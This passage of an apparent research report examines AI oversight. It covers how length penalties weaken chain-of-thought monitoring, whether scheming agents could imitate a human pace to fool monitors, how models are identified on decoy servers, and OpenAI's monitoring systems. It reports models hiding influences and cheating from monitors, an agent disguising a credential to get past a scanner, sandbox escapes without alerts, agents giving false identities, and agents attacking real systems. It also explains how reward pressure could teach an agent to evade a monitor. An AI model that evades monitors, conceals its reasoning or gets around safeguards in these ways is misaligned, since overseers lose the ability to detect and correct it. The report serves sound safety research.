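The automatic review in Codex is more relevant to bundling. Before a tool call that needs special permission runs, a second model examines it and can block it or ask the user. OpenAI tested this reviewer on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. This suggests that checking individual calls can work even against agents that make many calls. However, OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate and chose runs it knew were involved in the attack. The result also doesn't show whether the reviewer would do as well if the agents packed the same actions into fewer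 calls.

Finally, OpenAI claims that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's assessment did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, so it neither supports nor contradicts this claim. A day's warning could have been enough to prevent the break-in, but the alert of 27 June had given OpenAI two weeks' warning and the break-in still happened. OpenAI now expects people who receive such a warning to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

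## Whether saving tokens makes an agent's reasoning harder to monitor

A monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning, like the one OpenAI says would have given it a day's warning, works only if the agent writes down what it is planning. Writing takes tokens and time, so one view is that pressure to save them hides misconduct, because the agent will write down less of its plan for the monitor to read.

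Writing less reasoning used to save little money. Providers bill written reasoning as output, and halving all output in the University of Washington's logs would have cut spending by less than 6%. Output's share of spending grows as cached tokens get cheaper. In the example of the ten checks, output makes up about 8% of the cost of ten separate calls at the old Opus prices and about 21% at Claude Fable 5.2 prices. Saving time is a stronger reason to be brief, since writing takes about half the time of a typical step.

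### What a length penalty rewards

Developers can train a model to write less, just as they can train it to make fewer tool calls. The simplest reward is

reward = c − w·n,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the number of tokens the model wrote, and w is the penalty per token. If w is 0.0001, a correct answer earns 0.9 after 1,000 tokens and 0.7 after 3,000.

A 20-token sentence then incurs a penalty of 0.002, so training favours keeping it only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.2 percentage points. A fourth check of a simple sum probably helps less than that, and a monitor loses no useful information without it. But a sentence such as "the user seems to want this answer, so I'll give it" may also help too little to be kept, because the model can follow the user's wish without writing it down.

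A length penalty is less likely to remove reasoning that the model needs to solve a task, because dropping it lowers the score. The penalty should therefore harm monitoring most when misconduct takes little thought, such as copying a hint, which needs no written reasoning. Planning an attack with many steps probably does need it. A mild penalty might still leave an admission of misconduct in place, because admissions are short.

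### Experiments with length penalties

In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three small open-weight models on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, using three methods of controlling response length. The first cut every attempt off at a fixed number of tokens. The second put a target length in the prompt and penalised the model for missing it in either direction. The third gave correct attempts a bonus for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem, or a penalty for being longer.

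The team then planted an influence in the model's input. A second model read only the written reasoning and judged whether the influence had changed the answer. In one test, the model advised a user whose views it could see or infer. In the other, it answered medical exam questions that contained a misleading suggestion, such as a claim that most colleagues believe A is correct.

Some answers would have matched the suggestion anyway, and the team's score, which OpenAI researchers devised in 2025, allows for this:

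score = min(1, F/R) × √(T₀·T₁)

R = (P₁ − P₀)/P₁.

P₁ is the share of answers that match the suggestion when it is present, and P₀ is the share that match it when it is absent. If the suggestion raises that share from 20% to 50%, R is 0.6, so the suggestion caused at least 60% of the matching answers. F is the share of matching answers that the monitor flags. T₀ is the share of responses it leaves unflagged when there was no suggestion, and T₁ is the share it leaves unflagged when there was a suggestion but the answer didn't match it. A perfect score is 1, but a monitor can reach it while flagging some of the wrong answers, because nobody can tell which individual answers the suggestion caused.

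In the advice test, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, although some wrote up to 70% less. Even the shortest reasoning opened with a summary of the user's views. In the medical test, most models lost 0.1 or less, but all three with the lowest target, 512 tokens, lost more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The results may differ because a model can hardly advise someone without considering who they are, but in the medical test it can pick the colleagues' answer and write out a clinical argument for it.

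The reasoning obscured the suggestion's influence in two ways. At the lowest target, Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the suggestion. Among the responses that followed the suggestion, the share in which the monitor judged that the model had ignored it rose from 6% to 40%. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the suggestion but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had already reached. Such cases rose from 11% to 37%.

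An operator couldn't have spotted the problem from length alone. Olmo3-7B at the lowest target wrote more than Qwen3-8B trained with the fixed cut-off, yet Olmo3-7B scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. The drop in score depended more on how much training had shortened a model's reasoning from its original length.

Little (2026), in *Length Penalties Make Chain-of-Thought Less Monitorable*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B. According to a summary on NeuronFeed, the monitor's detection of misleading hints fell after training from 60% to 48% for the smaller model and from 69% to 49% for the larger one, while the hints still influenced the answers at nearly the same rate. Little also deleted random sentences from the original reasoning until it was as short as the trained models' reasoning. The shortened original still mentioned the hints far more often than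 the trained models did. Training had therefore removed a larger share of the hint mentions than of the text in general, as expected from the arithmetic of the 20-token sentence.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found substantial losses in monitorability when training sharply shortened the reasoning and the model was influenced by a hint it could follow without mentioning it. Earlier results are also mixed. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found that a length penalty made reasoning less monitorable in toy tasks, while MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect from a penalty on word count. The models in the 2025 study did learn to evade the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because the program counted words by the spaces between them.

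Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tested a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. After 200 training steps with a length penalty, its reasoning on a set of hard science questions had shrunk from an average of 71 sentences to 24. Another model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 on whether a person could follow it and whether it contained everything needed to reach the same output, two measures proposed in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). The combined rating fell only from 3.79 to 3.48, but a complete solution can score well on these measures even if the model leaves out a hint that swayed it.

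Shortening a model's reasoning can also change how much it misbehaves. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* that it often made models less safe or more prone to hallucination. In the medical test, one of the penalties made Olmo3-7B about 15 percentage points more likely to be swayed by one type of suggestion, though none of the penalties made models more likely to flatter the user.

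Lewis-Lim and colleagues found a further cost for anyone who reads reasoning to predict what a model will do next. They had other models predict its answer to a similar question, with and without seeing its reasoning on the first one, and calculated

gain = (a₁ − a₀)/(1 − a₀),

where a₁ and a₀ are the predictors' accuracy with and without the reasoning. For the original Olmo3-7B, the reasoning raised accuracy from 64% to 78%, a gain of 38%. After training, at the lowest target, the gain was 22%. It fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and method. Most of the loss arose because the trained models gave less consistent answers when asked the same question repeatedly, which no explanation could have made predictable.

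### Longer reasoning that tells a monitor nothing

OpenAI's 2025 work on measuring monitorability found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, according to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026). That paper reports an exception in DiffusionGemma, which wrote less than its sister model Gemma on every test, though monitors did about as well with either. However, the paper's researchers suspect that DiffusionGemma sometimes reasons in ways its text doesn't show.

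An experiment by Anwar and colleagues separates length from content more cleanly. They first trained a small coding model to pass the tests it could see, by cheating if necessary, and to hide the cheating from a monitor that read its reasoning. They then trained copies of it further, rewarding one set for every token of reasoning and another for reasoning that made the model's own program easier to predict. For the second set, they limited how far the link between reasoning and program could change.

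| Further training | Average reasoning length | Cheating programs detected | Other programs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 tokens | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for length | 233 tokens | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Reward for informative reasoning | 237 tokens | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Making the reasoning four times longer barely helped the monitor. This is an extreme case, because the model had learned to conceal its cheating. A related result suggests that reasoning can be both short and open. When the team gave the same kind of further training to the version of GPT-OSS-120B with shortened reasoning, it recovered 56% of the lost rating on the science questions and kept 80% of the token savings.

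Models can also leave an influence out of their reasoning without pressure to be brief. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) describes a test in which worked examples hinted at the position of the right answer. The hints changed 10% to 34% of answers, depending on the model and how the hints were delivered. In six of the seven models, the monitor caught an average of 5% of those changes. It caught 60% across the models when the instructions stated the position, even though they also told the model to conceal it. Longer reasoning would help the monitor detect the influence of the worked examples only if the model stated the pattern.

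### Google's training accident

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that penalized the model for taking shortcuts, such as gaming a test instead of solving the problem. The penalty accidentally applied to the content of the model's written reasoning as well.

Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives the detailed figures in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, the model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. Anyone who counted only the open mentions would have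 concluded that the model was behaving much better.

This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, and the mentions stayed roughly constant in that run. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions.

The accidental penalty applied to content, not length, so it bears on length penalties only by analogy. Both kinds of penalty discourage writing a sentence more than they discourage doing what it describes. But a length penalty should have a weaker effect, because it penalises an admission no more than any other sentence of the same length, while a content penalty targets the admission itself. OpenAI had deliberately tried penalising content in *CoT Monitoring* (2025). Light pressure produced better-behaved models, but under too much pressure the models hid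 their intent and still cheated at a significant rate. The paper suggests that developers may have to give up such training to keep reasoning readable, and calls the lost benefit a "monitorability tax".

### Reasoning between tool calls

All these penalties act on text, but the way an agent calls tools also affects how much it writes. If an agent runs ten checks separately and the third returns "permission denied", it may explain in its next reply why it is going to try another way in. If it runs all ten in a single program, it can't write that explanation between checks.

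Separate calls also let a monitor compare the agent's reasoning with its actions. The cheating coding model in the experiment by Anwar and colleagues often described a general solution in its reasoning and then wrote a program with the tests' answers built in. In those cases the reasoning alone looked honest, so a monitor could have noticed the mismatch only by also reading the program.

More calls don't guarantee more reasoning, though. The median reply in the Washington logs was only about 160 words, including the tool call. Writing thirty tokens of explanation before each of ten calls would cost about 1.2 cents on Claude Fable 5.2 and take about five seconds at Codex's speed, while re-reading the context ten times costs about 24 cents. An operator therefore saves much more by removing round trips than by removing the comments between them. But removing the round trips removes the comments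 too, so pressure to bundle calls may matter more to a monitor than pressure to write tersely.

A long program is hard to review, but it has one advantage over written reasoning for monitors. A model making separate tool calls can try a second password after the first is refused without ever writing that it intends to. A program that does the same has to contain the instruction, so part of the plan must appear in the code even if the model leaves it out of its reasoning.

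The experiments on length penalties don't show how much this matters in practice. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered using a benchmark that gives agents a hidden harmful task alongside an ordinary one, but even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete its tasks reliably enough to be worth testing. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face planned openly, but some had unusually large reasoning budgets, so they are poor evidence of what agents would write under a strict length penalty.

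### Whether models will go on reasoning in text

For *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues asked 25 experts from AI developers, government, universities and non-profit organisations how oversight of AI is likely to change. The report's summary calls written reasoning the most informative signal monitors currently have, but "under significant pressure". Watching only an agent's actions provides a minimum level of oversight, and works best when the harmful actions are obviously incriminating. Opening a file of passwords might be obviously incriminating, but opening a customer's file during a support task would not be.

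UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that the experts disagreed about whether watching an agent's actions, together with safeguards such as blocking or rolling back suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm. Those who think it would be enough have less reason to worry about terse reasoning.

They also disagreed about whether models will keep reasoning in text. A model with a latent reasoning architecture reasons in its internal state and writes none of it down. This would be the extreme case of saving tokens, and a monitor of written reasoning would have nothing to read, even if the length penalty were lenient. Taylor, writing in a personal capacity, judged in May that overseers could usually catch models that deliberately did bad things, but thought this might be an unusually easy period for oversight.

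The question became more pressing in September, when Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed press reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that week, and Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) described it as more capable than earlier models and better at avoiding monitoring. The technique may not be responsible, since a more capable model might be harder to monitor for other reasons.

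## Whether a scheming agent could pace itself like a person

If models write down less of their reasoning, monitors will have to rely more on what agents do and when they do it. A scheming agent might respond by slowing its actions to about the speed of a person at a keyboard. It would have to be able to keep that pace, and an instruction, its training or its own decision would have to lead it to do so. Researchers have measured how well agents follow instructions about time, but they have barely studied whether training could produce a human pace or whether an agent would adopt one unprompted.

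Some agents already pass as human by the crudest standard, Palisade's 1.7-second threshold, without trying to. But people also work at an irregular pace. They type familiar commands quickly, stop to think about a surprising result, break for lunch and go home. To imitate that, an agent would have to control the gaps between many commands over hours or days.

### Following instructions about time

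Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, ran the closest test so far. They took 222 tasks, from exam questions to coding and research projects, and asked agents to work on them for a full stated period, from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent attempted each task once at each of three requested durations, the longest typically 16 times the shortest. A timer outside the agent's container recorded how long each attempt took.

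| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical miss | Increase in running time when the request was 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | Factor of 2.9 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | Factor of 1.8 | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | Factor of 1.2 | 12.1 times |

Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task needed, whatever the request. The difference between Astra and Fable comes mainly from the models, because it persisted when the team swapped the scaffolds on 34 of the tasks. In Claude Code, Astra finished on time in 27% of runs and Fable in 5%. In Codex, Astra finished on time in 61% and Fable in 1%.

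Astra often filled the requested time by waiting. The team reviewed 49 of its on-time runs on practical tasks. Astra was still making progress near the end in 11 of them, re-checked earlier work in 24, and ran a command that paused until the time was up in 14. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did not test deception, and they warn that such pauses are not evidence of evading a monitor. An agent that finishes early after being told to fill an hour may have nothing better to do. Still, the pauses show that an agent with a shell can easily wait.

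*AgentTime* measured the length of whole tasks, though, not the gaps between actions. An agent could fill an hour exactly by working at full speed for ten minutes and pausing for fifty, which is not how a person would work. But an imitation wouldn't need to be accurate to within 5%, because people's timing varies so much. No one appears to have publicly reported an experiment that tested whether a detector could distinguish people from agents told to space their actions as a person would.

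### How well models judge elapsed time

A model has no built-in clock. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) distinguishes two states: the model is active while it reads and writes, and on standby while it waits for input. During writing, it could in principle estimate the time from its own output:

elapsed time ≈ tokens written / tokens per second.

Zhu and colleagues estimated Codex's speed at 61 tokens a second, so 610 tokens would mean that ten seconds had passed. The model processes nothing while on standby, so it can't tell a one-second pause from an hour-long one unless the next input contains some clue.

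To make the estimate, the model must also work out its own speed, which depends on the hardware and the provider's load. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models to predict how long they would take on 68 short tasks. GPT-5's median estimate was about six times too long and GPT-4o's almost four times. The two small open-weight models' estimates did not correlate significantly with the actual times. GPT-5 also tended to give longer estimates for harder-sounding tasks. On 11 pairs of tasks where the harder-sounding one was actually quicker, it picked the slower task only twice. On tasks with several steps and tools, estimates were off by a factor of five to ten, and GPT-4o estimated after completing some ten-minute tasks that they had taken 30 seconds.

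Newer models are much better at judging how long a task took if they can look at a record. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long 23 finished tasks had taken. With the session intact, GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by only 7%. When the team removed timestamps and other clues, Sol was off by a factor of 5.4, and Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra by a factor of about 2.6. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short exam questions. The agents seem to work out the time from their logs.

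A poor sense of time is therefore a small obstacle for an agent that can freely check a clock, but acting on the reading is a separate skill. On one exam question with a requested time of 75 seconds, Fable 5.1 thought for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, then started counting from that point and answered after 15 minutes in total. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested whether 18 models consider the time since the last message when they decide whether to call a tool again. Telling the models how much time had passed made no difference to how well most of them matched people's judgement, and improved the rest by at most 4%.

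### How training could change an agent's pace

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in the same scaffold, so Astra's better timekeeping came from a change in the model. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that training models to follow instructions about duration could produce this ability, but they didn't test this.

*Engagement Process* (2026) describes a reward of roughly this kind. The prompt states a time limit, and the model receives a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and its written solution fits within a budget of B tokens, and 0 otherwise. Comparison models were rewarded for correctness alone. The token budget sets only an upper limit, so it encourages a model to hurry but not to slow down. A developer could just as easily set a minimum time between actions, perhaps for a legitimate reason such as not overloading other people's websites.

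Training could also produce a slower pace that nobody asked for. Suppose a developer penalises an agent whenever a monitor flags an attempt:

reward = c − w·f,

where c is 1 for success and 0 for failure, f is 1 if the monitor flags the attempt and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the size of the penalty. Suppose also that the monitor reacts partly to speed. With invented figures and a penalty of 0.5, the average rewards might be:

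| Type of attempt | Succeeds | Monitor flags it | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden shortcut, taken quickly | 100% | 60% | 0.70 |
| Forbidden shortcut, taken slowly | 100% | 20% | 0.90 |
| Honest work | 40% | 2% | 0.39 |

Training would therefore gradually replace the quick shortcut with the slow one. The model wouldn't need to know that a monitor existed, let alone plan to deceive it. Some attempts would happen to be slower, the monitor would flag fewer of them, and training would reinforce whatever they had in common. The resulting agent would misbehave without scheming, although its logs might look the same as a schemer's. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning worked similarly. The model mentioned its shortcuts less but still took them.

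A much heavier penalty, above about 3.3, would favour honest work in this example. Time pressure would also weaken the effect. The quick shortcut would score higher again if the reward also deducted more than 0.20 for the slow shortcut's extra time. The pressure to save time, which encourages agents to bundle commands, therefore discourages them from imitating a person.

All this can happen only if the monitor's verdict depends on timing and the agent's attempts vary in pace. The mechanism is plausible but undemonstrated, since no public experiment appears to have trained an agent against such a monitor.

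### Whether an agent would slow down unprompted

There is no public evidence that an agent has ever chosen a human pace to mislead a monitor. The evidence that one might is indirect, mainly that models increasingly suspect when they are being tested and sometimes act differently as a result.

In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) report that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI summarises the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were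 reading it. Agents can also learn a lot about their surroundings. In April, an open-source agent that AISI had put in an isolated environment identified the institute by name, despite the team's precautions.

An agent that considers whether it is being tested can still get the answer wrong. In the AISI incident of July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. An agent that makes this mistake might see no reason to hide or slow down while doing real harm.

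It is less clear how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about whether those choices made the model behave better or worse.

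One small experiment did find a large effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding a sentence to the prompt that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 may have behaved better because it expected someone to check, or it may have taken the sentence as a hint about what the task was for.

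OpenAI's tests come closer to the case of an agent under surveillance. Agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when the company told them that a monitor was watching, 凤凰网 reports. They made this change without being asked, but it was a change in what they wrote, and none of these results is about how fast agents act.

Agents sometimes misrepresent themselves without being told to. In the *Say Shibboleth* experiments on decoy servers, Pasquini and colleagues found that agents gave at least one false model name in 32% of runs. In 25% of runs, the agent gave both a false name and its true one. One agent running on Grok 4.6 introduced itself as GPT-4o, gave its real name a few minutes later, and used 69 different versions of its identity over the whole run. Most false names belonged to retired models or were placeholders, so many were probably attempts to get past a form. To imitate a person convincingly,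 an agent would have to be far more consistent for as long as it was working.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation reporting that agents, apparently in OpenAI's internal runs, used an outside signal to find out when their runs would end. This behavior concerned how much time the agents had left, not how fast they appeared to be working.

The absence of evidence is not very reassuring. If a model considers in nearly every test that it may be under test, its normal pace there doesn't show how it would behave when it felt unobserved. A model might also decide to slow down without mentioning it in its written reasoning, because deciding to wait a little before the next command takes much less thought than problems that models can already solve without writing anything down. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that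 would take a strong student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

### What slowing down would cost

The main drawback for the agent is lost time. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face involved about 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days. At one action a minute, they would have taken 293 hours, or more than twelve days without a break. An agent that also worked only eight hours a day, five days a week, would have needed over seven weeks.

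Splitting the work among several agents would take less time, but together they would no longer pass for a person. About 700 agents joined the July attack. If each had taken an equal share at one action a minute, they would have finished in under half an hour, but the targets would have received about 700 actions a minute, which no person could send. Many steps in an attack also depend on the results of earlier ones, so agents can't take them all at once. A single slow agent might need fewer actions, since most of those in July failed. But making many attempts is one of an agent's advantages over a person, and an agent that acted once a minute could have made only about 6,500 attempts in the same four and a half days.

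Short pauses add almost nothing to an agent's bill, because the model does no work while it waits and the prompt cache keeps its context ready. Longer pauses are expensive because the cache can expire after five minutes, which raises the cost of a typical re-read of the context from about $0.06 to $0.74 at the old Opus prices. A 100-step task would cost about $7 with short pauses. If every pause outlasted the cache, the task would cost about $75 and take more than eight hours longer.

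But a person doesn't stop for five minutes after every command. If only one step in twenty followed a long break, the same task would cost a little over $10, so the price of tokens alone is unlikely to stop an agent from pacing itself roughly like a person.

Besides pausing, an agent that wanted to look like a person would have to stop bundling commands, because people tend to type one short command at a time. In the example of the ten checks, making ten separate calls on Claude Fable 5.2 costs about twice as much as making one bundled call, and at one call a minute the checks would take ten minutes instead of well under one.

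These costs affect the agent only through its training, instructions and scaffold, but those can limit how slowly it works. If the scaffold stops a task after an hour, an agent taking one step a minute gets only 60 steps. An agent working for an ordinary user also has someone waiting. A developer would probably want to know why a 100-step repair took an hour and 40 minutes when it normally needs 11 minutes of the model's time. An agent that had escaped its operator's limits would have more freedom to wait.

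### What an agent still reveals when it hides something

Other habits could identify an agent even if it kept a human pace. In the Munich study of browsing agents, classifiers found every agent even when the team replayed real people's mouse movements. *Say Shibboleth* offers evidence from attacks on servers.

Pasquini and colleagues built three decoys that offered an attacker something valuable, such as login keys. To get it, the agent had to state which model was behind its requests, and on two of the decoys it also had to write short documents, such as a log entry or a plan for reversing a change. The team ran 15 models in several scaffolds, with seven goals that included stealing data and getting in unnoticed.

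They identified the model in two ways. One rule took the first plausible name the agent gave, ignoring placeholders and a prepared list of retired models. A classifier split the agent's writing into sequences of two to five characters and found the model whose earlier writing was most similar. The combined method used the name if there was a valid one and the classifier otherwise. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

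| Decoy | Stated name only | Writing only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server offering tools to agents | 88% | 45% | 91% |
| Desk that approves changes | 90% | 54% | 92% |
| Remote login | 84% | Not collected | Not applicable |

The classifier's combined accuracy stayed between 90% and 92% on scaffolds or goals it had not seen in training. Most of that accuracy comes from agents stating what they are. Accuracy from writing alone is much lower, and fell as low as 36% on an unfamiliar goal.

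So the team also tested agents that had a reason to lie. They instructed six models never to reveal their identity and to give a particular false name. The agents gave the false name in 92% of runs. Accuracy at identifying models by their stated names fell from 95% to 8%, while accuracy at identifying them by their writing fell only from 81% to 77%. (These runs covered six models and one goal, so the 81% isn't comparable with the 54% for all 15 models.) When the team accepted a stated name only if it belonged to a model whose writing they had on file, and otherwise went by the writing, overall accuracy was 79%. All three false names belonged to models they had no writing for, which made the lies easier to discard.

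Using a fourth decoy, the team identified scaffolds with 92% accuracy, ranging from 87% for Hermes Agent and OpenClaw to 96% for Claude Code. The Claude Code figure is hard to interpret because that scaffold ran only Claude Opus 5, which ran in no other scaffold. Three of the misidentified sessions had only four to six requests.

The instruction to hide their names covered only what the agents said about themselves. Nobody asked them to slow down, so the experiment didn't test whether they could imitate a person's pace. It does show that an agent can obey an order to conceal something and still reveal it in another way. Slowing down alone would probably not have hidden these models, because a model's writing style shouldn't depend on how long it waits before sending the text.

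It might still have hidden that they were agents. The classifier always attributes the text to one of the known models. A person who had a chatbot fill in the paperwork would match a model just as well, and *Say Shibboleth* includes no human attackers for comparison.

### What slowness changes for each observer

An agent that slows to a human pace causes the most difficulty for an outside defender, because speed is one of the few things that defender can measure. At that pace, speed no longer suggests an agent and may even suggest a person. In the odds formula used earlier for the May intrusion, a pace twice as common among people as among agents would halve the odds that the intruder is an agent. The content of the commands would still provide evidence, but it would have to outweigh the misleading pace.

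An agent that slows to a human pace can give the defender more time to react. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's clusters in 13 hours or less. A single agent acting once a minute could take at most 780 actions in that time, so an attack that needed more would have taken longer. Passing for a person also wouldn't clear an agent of suspicion on a server that nobody outside the company should be using, because a human outsider would be an intruder there too.

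An agent can't pass as a person to its operator's monitor by working at a human pace, because the operator already knows it is an agent. The monitor can also see the delays, since the log includes commands that only wait, and the token counts show when a pause has outlasted the prompt cache. Neither proves bad intent, because agents also wait for builds and other people's servers or, as in *AgentTime*, because a user told them to keep working. But the monitor can look at what the agent did before and after the pause.

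A monitor that reads an agent's tool calls can still miss misconduct. In another AISI experiment, researchers had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the least protected version of the sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 was a pre-release model with its safeguards off, and it still refused 64% of the time. If it refused equally often in the least protected version, about one run in six there ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

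A slower agent's calls would at least be easier to check. The reviewer in the earlier example, who needed 30 seconds per step, fell behind a single busy agent but could read every call made by two agents that each took one step a minute.

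## What this means for the design of oversight

An overseer can't count on a misbehaving agent to reveal itself by its speed, or to work slowly enough for a person to keep up. Overseers can design around this in three broad ways. They can use behavioural signatures as a first alarm that takes few resources to run, and look closely only at the sessions that trigger it. They can judge what an agent does, action by action and over a whole session. Or they can limit what the agent can do, so that its pace and style matter less.

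### Using signatures as a first alarm

A first alarm runs on every session, so it has to be cheap. An operator can collect timings and command counts for almost nothing. Having a model read a finished session costs about $0.74 at the old Opus prices, if the session is as long as the median context in the University of Washington's logs. Reading 10,000 sessions would cost about $7,400. If an alarm picked out 105 of them, as in the earlier invented example of agents that depart from their usual pattern, reading those would cost about $78.

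The alarm in that example missed half of the misbehaving sessions, though, and a careful reader can't make up for this, because those sessions never reach the reader:

share caught = share the alarm flags × share of flagged cases the reader recognises.

If we assume the reader recognises 90% of the misconduct it reads, the two stages together catch 45% of all misconduct. Reading every session would catch 90%, at about 95 times the price.

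Companies that run their own models can also monitor them with activation probes, which are small classifiers that detect patterns in the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes. Probes add little computation because the model has to compute those numbers anyway. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat to earn a reward, and describes probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells tools for inspecting models, so it has an interest in the result. Probes don't rely on the gaps between commands or on how an agent groups them, so an agent probably couldn't avoid detection just by slowing down.

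Outside defenders and firms that rent an agent from a provider can't use probes, because they don't have access to the model's internal activity. Signatures are therefore more valuable to them, especially on systems that no honest agent should be using.

### Judging actions and whole sessions

An agent's pace is weak evidence of whether it is breaking a rule, but its actions can show this directly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained to work alone for long periods. On one task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions from the servers that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential, so the model disguised the credential. The model wrote, both in its reasoning and in comments to the user, that it was getting around the scanner. OpenAI points out that every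 step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the outcome.

A monitor can judge both single actions and whole sessions. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* used a model to label both in tests of hacking skill, each of which had rules about which systems the agent could attack and how. Every model tested tried to cheat in some of its attempts. The researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating they had found by hand. They treat their counts as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss cases.

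Asking the models about their cheating was less reliable, because they didn't consistently admit to it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to write before each action, rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that broke the rules. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have had nothing to judge in those cases.

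*astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as saying that it takes the decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability very seriously. If monitorability declines similarly in future models, the company expects soon to be much less confident that its current systems can detect many kinds of misconduct.

A monitor also needs a standard for judging actions. AISI's tests came with explicit rules, but a user who asks an agent to "fix the failing tests" seldom lists what it mustn't touch. The monitor then has to infer what the user would allow, and it will sometimes be wrong.

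### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI's published accounts describe several systems that judge content. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking was reviewing 99.9% of the traffic from the company's internal coding agents. OpenAI then built a separate monitor for the long-running model, after incidents like the one with the scanner led the company to pause access to that model. In August, after the intrusion at Hugging Face, it introduced stricter rules for training and evaluation, which SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* summarises.

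| | Internal coding agents (March) | Long-running model (July) | Training and evaluation (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the monitor reads | Everything the agent read and did, including its written reasoning | The whole session so far | The model's internal activity at every token, then the reasoning and tool calls of suspicious runs |
| When it acts | Within about 30 minutes of the session's end | During the session | During the run |
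| What happens next | People review the more serious cases | The monitor pauses the session and alerts the user | Staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false |
| Reported result or cost | Attempts to get around restrictions, but no sabotage or scheming | Caught considerably more misconduct in replays than before | Uses about 20% of the computing power it monitors |

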